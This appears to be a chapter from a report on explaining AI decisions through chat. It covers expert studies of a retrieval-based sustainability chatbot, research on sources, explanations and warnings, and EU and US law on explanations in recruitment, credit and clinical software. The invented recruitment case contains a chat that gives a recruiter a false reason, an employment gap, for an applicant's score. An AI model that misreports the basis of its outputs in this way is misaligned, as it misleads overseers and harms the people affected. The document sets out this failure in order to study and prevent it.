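Rerunning a prediction can test a stated reason, but not a claim about the world, such as that a bottle deposit scheme reduced litter in another city. To check such a claim, the reader has to go to the document behind the answer. In *SpheriCity*, Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026) describe a chat designed to make this easy for experts on the circular economy, who study how cities can keep materials in use and plastic waste out of the environment.

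SpheriCity answers questions about this subject from 36 reports on individual places, totaling about 2,800 pages. It does not explain a predictive model, so its users have no score or automated decision to review. It is still relevant to conversational explanations because experts judged the length, detail and sourcing of its answers, and an answer about a prediction can fail a professional in any of these respects.

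The software first divides the reports into passages and stores the report's name and page number with each one. When a user asks a question, it finds the 40 passages closest to it in meaning, picks the 12 most relevant and gives them to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike the diabetes system, which used evidence that researchers had checked beforehand, SpheriCity selects new evidence for each question. A second version finds passages by following connections between the cities, organisations, materials and policies in the reports. In a third, GPT-4o mini merges the answers from the other two.

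The page numbers come from the stored passages, which makes invented references less likely. However, the instructions for the merged version tell the language model to write the file name and page into its answer, so it could still cite a real page that does not support the claim. Users can catch this mistake by opening the citation and reading the original passage. Qayyum and colleagues did not measure how often such mistakes occurred.

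### What won and lost the experts' trust

The researchers recruited six experts through their professional network. Each spent at least two hours rating 39 answers, three for each of 13 questions. One question was about common barriers to circularity in Southeast Asian cities, and another was about ways to increase recycling in a small rural city. The researchers had generated the answers beforehand, so the experts could not ask follow-up questions.

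The experts repeatedly mentioned sources in their comments. One liked answers with "citations to particular reports to back up claims", and another most trusted those that "directly referred to the report and page number". The three versions found passages in different ways, but all were meant to cite them, so the study did not compare answers with and without citations, and its evidence for the value of citations comes from the experts' comments.

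Errors of scope did the most damage. Some answers treated Florida as a city. Others used the report about Athens, Georgia, to answer questions about a group of cities that does not include Athens, and one answer about Southeast Asia mentioned Panama City. A page reference can't prevent this kind of error, because an answer can accurately summarize a genuine page about a city that the question doesn't cover. These experts noticed the errors, but a newcomer to the subject might not. Starting each answer with a list of the cities it covers would make such errors much easier to see.

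Qayyum and colleagues conclude that a single factual error is enough to disqualify a whole response in this field. That reaction is useful if it makes an expert check the other claims, but wasteful if she discards correct findings about five cities because of a mistake about a sixth. We can't tell from the study which happened, because the experts rated the answers and did not have to use them.

### Too general and too long

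Most complaints about detail came from three experts who discussed an early prototype in a design workshop. They objected to summaries that dropped caveats, and to generalisations across cities with different policies, which they thought could mislead even when each fact was right. They also distrusted fuller answers whose extra details had no support, and preferred a partial answer they could verify. In informal interviews, experts said that a long narrative can hide inconsistencies. The designers therefore used bullet points, which the six reviewers also preferred to long paragraphs.

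The ratings are less informative about these complaints. On a five-point scale, answers from the ordinary search scored 0.42 points higher for depth and 0.33 higher for accuracy than answers from the version that followed connections. The merged version was no better than the ordinary search, although it needed two drafts and a rewrite. The experts seem to have thought fairly well of both, since their ratings clustered towards the upper end of the scale.

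The depth score averages three statements: that the answer had an appropriate level of detail, avoided unnecessary detail, and covered enough. A shallow answer and an overlong one could therefore get the same score. One of the three statements in the accuracy score is that the expert would trust the answer without further verification. A careful professional should disagree with that even when the answer is correct. According to the written comments, the versions with the higher accuracy ratings sometimes contained subtle hallucinations and overgeneralisations.

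The experts saw the answers as starting points. One found them valuable for "general knowledge of an issue", but said the right level of detail depended on whether the text was for teaching or for a policy recommendation. Another said that "it's hard to capture everything in one response" and suggested adding recommended reading. These experts have to justify their advice to other people, so even with a good summary they still have to find and read the evidence.

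Users made similar complaints about general chatbots much earlier. In *Beyond ChatBots*, Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) asked eight people to plan a trip with ChatGPT, and seven called its answers wordy and generic. Several stopped it mid-reply. One said, "I had to remember to tell it stuff about me". The researchers' own planning tool had a box for personal preferences, but one participant still complained that it lacked a travel agent's knowledge of what to ask at the start. An answer may therefore be generic because the model lacks details about the user's situation and does not ask for them. The participants were laypeople using a 2023 model, but this explanation also fits the generic advice that disappointed users of the diabetes system.

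Answers are probably too long partly because of how language models are trained. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people tend to prefer longer answers, and that developers tune models to such preferences. They also cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations. Professionals who complain about length may therefore be using models tuned to other people's preferences.

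### One question answered in three ways

Suppose a water company uses a model to predict which pipes will break within five years. The model ranks a pipe in Mill Lane above one in Station Road, and the engineer who plans the replacements asks why (all details are invented). A shallow answer might read:

> Mill Lane has a higher predicted risk because of several factors, including its age and its history. Older pipes are generally more likely to break.

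A long one might read:

> Water pipes fail for many reasons, and predicting failures is a complex task. The Mill Lane pipe dates from 1958, when builders often used cast iron, which can corrode in acidic soil. The Station Road pipe dates from 1971. Traffic, frost and changes in pressure can also weaken a pipe. The model takes earlier breaks into account, and Mill Lane has had three, while Station Road has none on record, although records do not always go back equally far. Overall, the risk is 31% for Mill Lane and 18% for Station Road. Both pipes need regular monitoring, and it is advisable to weigh costs, disruption and local priorities before deciding on a replacement.

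A specific, checkable answer might read:

> The model gives Mill Lane a 31% risk and Station Road 18%. Recorded breaks account for 9 points of the 13-point difference, and age accounts for the other 4. Mill Lane broke in 2019, 2020 and 2023 (maintenance log, entries 212, 240 and 305). Station Road has no recorded breaks, but its log starts in 2021.

The long answer may contain no false statement, but the engineer can't tell which parts describe the model's calculation. It lists soil and frost alongside age and earlier breaks, though the model may not use soil or frost. The remark about records is too vague to act on. She learns from the third answer, which is about half as long, that two of Mill Lane's three breaks happened before anyone kept a log for Station Road. She can look for older repair records and, if she finds any, enter them in a what-if analysis, which might change the ranking.

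The software would need computed attributions for both pipes, access to the maintenance log and the date each log begins. A dialogue model that has only the two scores can produce the first two answers but would have to make up the third, and shortening the reply would not help.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Experts say they trust what they can verify, but this doesn't show that sources improve their decisions. Kim and colleagues measured how sources affect decisions, though with laypeople. In their experiment, 308 adults in the United States answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one prepared answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.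 As in SpheriCity, there was no predictive model to explain. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how Theta had reached it.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
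| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Useful scepticism should have this effect, whereas general distrust would lower agreement with both.

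There were also signs of general distrust. In written comments, 29 participants said they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no sources, and 28 said they had done so when it gave no explanation. Rejecting answers for these reasons also means rejecting some correct ones. Participants rejected about a third of the correct answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, compared with a fifth of those that came with both.

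The best format depends on how often the model is right. At Theta's 50%, participants had the highest average accuracy, 52.6%, with sources alone. If a model were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would score 74.2% with both and 69.2% with sources alone. With both, they would catch fewer of the model's errors but also reject fewer of its correct answers. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%, so distrusting a good system can lower accuracy a lot. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real users would probably come to trust such a system more.

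Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. The links may not explain all of this difference, since more careful participants may have been more likely to open them. Even among participants who opened a source, nearly two thirds of the final answers matched Theta's mistake.

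When Theta was wrong, sources also made people more confident in their own final answers, raising their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. All the links led to real and relevant pages, which mostly contained accurate information. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so differences between the questions could account for some of the effect. Kim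 and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. Designers should not remove them to make the text read better, because they are one of the few signs a reader gets that an answer may be wrong.

An explanation also made people less likely to write a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote down a question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it explained the answer. Participants could not receive a reply, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have helped. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as requests for sources or challenges to the reply. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19.

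The researchers limited each explanation to one paragraph of at most 180 words, so the experiment did not compare short explanations with long ones. One participant in the ChatGPT study said that the more explanation ChatGPT provided, the more they could rely on its answer. This is a poor rule if ChatGPT can generate additional text as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

### Who checks a chatbot about heart risk

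Users who know that chatbots make things up should be more likely to check their answers. *Show Me How* offers some evidence from 34 laypeople who played patients at risk of cardiovascular disease. Of these, 14 had little or no experience with conversational AI and 20 had used it before. A chat based on GPT-4 Turbo turned counterfactual explanations into advice on lowering the predicted risk, and interactive charts beside it compared the patient's measurements with healthier values.

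Among the experienced users, 65% used the charts to check the advice, compared with about 29% of the novices. Experienced users also asked more detailed follow-up questions and scored about 19% higher on tasks such as finding out what had raised a patient's risk. Novices often just thanked the chat or agreed with it. One explained, "[I] did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it". Trust ratings barely differed between the groups, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the difference in checking.

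Some of the probing was more useful than the rest. One experienced user asked what a ballpoint pen does, to see whether the chat would answer an unrelated question. This tests whether the chat stays on its subject, but a chat that does so can still give a patient bad advice about alcohol. Comparing the advice with the charts, or changing the value and watching the predicted risk, tests the claim itself. Another user was wary because ChatGPT has a reputation for plausible but wrong medical advice. That reputation is a good reason to check an answer, though it doesn't show whether that particular answer is wrong.

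The researchers found no hallucinated answers in the conversations, so the study can't show that the sceptics would have caught one. It also doesn't report whether anyone ignored good advice out of distrust. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, since people who choose to use chatbots may be more curious or more comfortable with technology.

### Warnings about errors

A warning is the easiest way to make users sceptical, and most chatbots already display one. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better than this generic disclaimer. They recruited 500 US adults online, as members of the public rather than as health professionals. One group saw only the generic disclaimer. Four other groups read a series of cards that each described a risk, gave a sample health conversation and explained what was wrong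 with the reply. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce them. All participants then viewed the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

Average trust in language models for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the risks arise made no significant difference. People who knew least about language models trusted them most at first, and the cards brought their trust closer to everyone else's.

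The cards had a smaller effect on what people would use. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and a traditional search for each kind of question. For medical questions, the cards shifted preference away from the language model by a modest 0.29 standard deviations, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis. The cards made no detectable difference to the preference for language models as emotional companions.

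Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes shortly after participants had read a series of examples of AI failure. They did not ask participants to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear whether people had trusted the models too much and the lower trust was an improvement. Some comments suggest useful scepticism. One participant, for example, had thought some of the sample replies were fine until the card pointed out the problem. Other comments suggest blanket distrust, such as "It feel like AI can not be trusted."

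The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, not a significant difference. Only participants who already understood language models well seemed to gain confidence. Professionals may react differently from either group, because a cardiologist, for example, can judge medical claims but may know little about how a chatbot produces them.

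Many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. A general warning leaves those decisions to the reader. The note that Station Road's log starts in 2021 points the engineer to a specific gap to investigate, without giving her reason to doubt the two risk figures or the three recorded breaks in Mill Lane.

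## What the law asks of explanations in high-risk decisions

An organisation that uses AI in decisions about people may have a legal duty to explain those decisions, whether or not it offers explanations by chat. In the EU, many of these duties come from the AI Act of 2024. The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which creates duties for both its supplier and the employer that uses it.

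### One rejected applicant

In an invented case, Ana applies for a payroll job. The employer's software extracts the facts from her CV, compares them with the job description and scores her 61 out of 100. It shortlists applicants who score at least 65. Ana would have made the list if she had held a payroll certificate mentioned in the job description. The recruiter asks the software's chat why she scored so low, and it replies that a nine-month gap in her employment suggests her knowledge is out of date. The gap did not affect her score. The recruiter finds the reply convincing and rejects her.

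The software company is the "provider" under the Act, the employer is the "deployer", and Ana is the affected person. The software relies on a language model from another developer.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply correct, complete and clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. The article does not prescribe a chat, a SHAP chart or any other method. Its express requirement of correctness applies to the instructions and does not extend to each reply that a chat generates. A reply with invented reasons would still defeat the article's purpose, because the recruiter can't interpret a score from a false account of it.

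Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a modest standard, because the article sets no limit on how often recruiters may accept wrong scores and does not expressly require a test with wrong scores, like the one in the loan approval experiment.

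Article 26 requires the employer to follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend the system if it presents a risk. The employer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell Ana that it is using a high-risk system in a decision about her, but this notice does not have to include reasons.

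Article 86 entitles Ana to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law does not already provide the right. The employer must give her the explanation, even though another company built the chat.

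A truthful explanation would be more complicated than the chat's reply. The missing certificate accounts for the low score. The gap did not affect the score, but it influenced the recruiter, so it is arguably one of the main elements of the decision. If the employer simply forwarded the reply, Ana would not learn that the certificate had mattered or that the software had given a false reason. To tell her both, the employer would need a record of the conversation.

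### Which date applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. The postponement came six days before many of those duties were due to apply, and the recitals attribute it to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which covers Article 86 |
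| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 86 is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone. Under the amended Article 113, provisions without a date of their own apply from 2 August 2026, so Ana formally has a right to an explanation already. It is doubtful whether she could use it in October 2026, because the right concerns decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The new dates do not resolve whether this blocks her claim. An employer could argue that no recruitment system is legally high-risk yet. Ana could answer that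 Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes recruitment.

The age of the software could matter more than the date of the rejection. If a system was on the market before the high-risk duties begin, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit of the same type and model reached the market. An employer could therefore buy a system in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027 and owe Ana nothing under Articles 13, 14 and 26, provided the design had not changed. The exemption's broad wording appears to remove her Article 86 right as well.

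Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to COBALT's *digital omnibus on ai*, a law firm's summary from 2026, the article's duties still apply from 2 August 2026. If the employer let Ana question the chat herself, she would have to know that it was an AI, but this rule would not ensure that its answers were correct.

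The other duty, in Article 4, concerns staff training. Employers used to have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union now asks them to take measures to support it, but not to guarantee any particular level.

### Compliance questions that a chat raises

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turn the Act's requirements for providers into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They developed the checklist with compliance staff and software developers at a bank, for recruitment software that uses another company's language model. They have not yet tested the checklist with users.

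One of their questions is whether the explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and how the provider verifies this. Ana's chat would fail this check. The provider could have found the problem by adding the certificate to her CV and rescoring it, then closing the employment gap and rescoring it again. Punzi and colleagues list a similar test, removing parts of a CV to see how the score changes, among the evidence a provider could collect. This kind of test works even when the developer keeps the language model's workings secret.

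They also ask whether the provider has considered that explanations from another company's language model may be unreliable, and what it does about this risk. They ask for evidence that the countermeasures against automation bias work, such as a comparison of two versions of the interface. A test that includes wrong scores could also provide this evidence, but good satisfaction ratings would not.

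Punzi and colleagues ask how recruiters learn that two candidates' scores are too close to separate statistically. A chatbot makes this harder because it can easily give a reason why one person scored 66 and another 64, even if a second run would reverse their order. It would be better for the software to report that the difference is not meaningful and give no reason for it.

These questions are the researchers' interpretation of the Act and often go further than its wording. For example, Article 13 requires that the employer be able to interpret the system's output, while the checklist includes a question about how the provider tests the accuracy of its explanations. A provider could meet the legal standard in another way, but it would still need an answer if an authority asked why recruiters should believe the chat's explanations.

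The provider of a high-risk system may lack the information needed for an explanation. A language model's developer must give the authorities detailed documentation of the model's training and design choices on request, but only has to give companies that build on the model a more general description. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers are expected to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. The EU's AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. Under the Omnibus, breaches of the duty to make these agreements can also lead to fines, which puts more pressure on both sides.

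Replacing the model that calculates the scores could count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of the system. It is less clear whether replacing only the model that writes the chat's replies would also count. The scores would stay the same, but recruiters might receive different reasons for them.

### Explaining an automated credit score

Credit assessment has the same new date as recruitment, 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). However, people can already demand an explanation of some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

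A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, how it worked. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The Court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a way that lets her understand which data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation or a what-if analysis. Part of the purpose is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively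 without knowing the reasons.

Suppose that a woman scores 430 and the phone company requires 450 (these figures are invented). Two changes of address in the past year lowered her score by 40 points, and a short credit history lowered it by 5. She asks a chat for the reasons and reads:

> Your score is below the required level mainly because you have a short credit history. This makes it harder to predict whether you will pay on time. You could improve your score by using a credit card and repaying it every month.

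This is concise and easy to understand, but it would almost certainly fail the Court's test, because it does not describe the principles the company actually applied. The advice is also bad, because even if she recovered all 5 points, she would still be 15 short. A better reply would be that the two changes of address lowered her score by 40 points and that without them she would have scored 470 and passed. She would then know to dispute the record of her addresses if it was wrong.

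A faithful explanation can also fail. Most people would not understand a list of 60 attributions, even if every value were accurate. A language model could help by selecting the important attributions and putting them into words, provided that it preserved their values and directions. The smaller models that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested often did not preserve them.

The woman can't tell from the text alone whether the chat's reply is faithful to the calculation. The Court's approach to trade secrets could help. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. If the authority received the calculation, it could compare the chat's reply with it, provided someone had kept the reply.

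The judgment concerns what a company owes the person it has assessed, so it does not directly govern a chat that only a loan officer uses. It becomes relevant when the officer copies the reply into a letter to the customer. These rules cover solely automated decisions, but a decision may still fall under them when an officer is involved. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Ana might argue similarly if her employer rejected everyone below 65 without any real review.

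*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not involve a language model, so applying it to explanations given in a chat is an inference, although the words "actually applied" make it a fairly safe one. No court is known to have ruled on such explanations, and the AI Act provisions described here do not set a separate standard for them.

### Independent review in US clinical software

US law instead uses explanations to help decide which clinical software to regulate as a medical device. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that the software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The condition gives patients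 no right to an explanation. Software that fails it loses the exemption and may need FDA review before sale, but the developer has not necessarily broken the law.

Other conditions also apply. For example, software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a tool that classifies photographs of skin lesions would remain a device no matter how well a chat explained its predictions.

The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the condition. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and the medical information that the software needs. It also recommends a plain-language summary of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data the software is based on and its validation results. The professional should also see the relevant information about the individual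 patient, including any values that are missing or unexpected. The FDA doubts that professionals can properly review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is urgent. The guidance does not bind developers, but a developer that ignores it risks a dispute about whether its product is exempt.

Before the 2026 revision, the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The quality of the professional's review matters more in these cases, because they see no alternatives that might prompt them to reconsider.

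Suppose software recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner because a test showed poor kidney function. A doctor can review this basis by checking the date of the test and the dosing guideline. But if she asks a chatbot for the reason and it replies that older patients often need lower doses, she may recognise this as true and approve the recommendation. She would then have reviewed a medical generalisation instead of the basis of the recommendation, so she would not find out if the kidney test belonged to another patient.

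The condition in the statute is that the professional can review the basis, whether through a chat or a fixed display. A developer that wants the exemption would still do better to show missing values on the screen than to leave them to the chat, because a doctor who assumes the record is complete has no reason to ask about them.

### Safeguards that researchers recommend

Researchers have proposed procedures that are stricter or more specific than the law. The table compares three of them with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

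| Procedure | What the AI Act requires | What researchers add |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Automatic records of events, which the deployer keeps for at least six months | A record of each explanation, its evidence, the model version and the reviewer's response |
| Escalation | People who can override or stop the system, and suspension if it presents a risk | Automatic checks that hold back a doubtful text until a person has reviewed it |
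| Own judgement first | A design that helps people stay aware of automation bias | A complete human evaluation before the AI's evaluation appears |

Article 12 requires logs that help to trace risks and monitor the system, but it does not expressly require a transcript of every chat. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the logs record each call to an outside language model, the model's version and its output. With these details, Ana's employer could find out where the remark about her employment gap came from. Article 86 sets no deadline for her request, so an employer that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to answer a request made later. Longer storage also has a drawback, because the transcripts contain personal data about every applicant whom recruiters discussed.

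*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes escalation rules for medication instructions that a language model writes for patients. If an instruction contradicts the recorded dose or leaves out a safety warning, the software holds it back until a qualified person has reviewed it. Supervisors also watch for repeated problems and adjust the rules. The automatic checks serve as signs of risk, and people make the final judgement.

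A recruitment chat could use the same approach and hold back any reply that gives a reason not found in the computed explanation, such as Ana's employment gap. The recruiter would then have to wait, and the employer would need someone who could judge the reply. Jerry and colleagues built the system but report no user study, so it is unknown how many errors the checks would catch or how many good texts they would delay.

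*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before seeing the AI's. The tool then displays the two side by side, with passages from the document that support the AI's judgement on each criterion. The researchers demonstrated it on a single academic paper and did not measure whether reviewers caught more mistakes.

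Participants in the loan approval experiment also answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers, which is a reason for caution. But an early judgement also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's advice. If Ana's recruiter had written "suitable, but lacks the certificate" and then rejected her because of an employment gap, the employer could see that the chat had probably changed the decision.

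These procedures all take time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The paper draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. A faithful chat can supply some of the knowledge, but Ana's recruiter is unlikely to ask it anything if she has only 15 seconds for each applicant.
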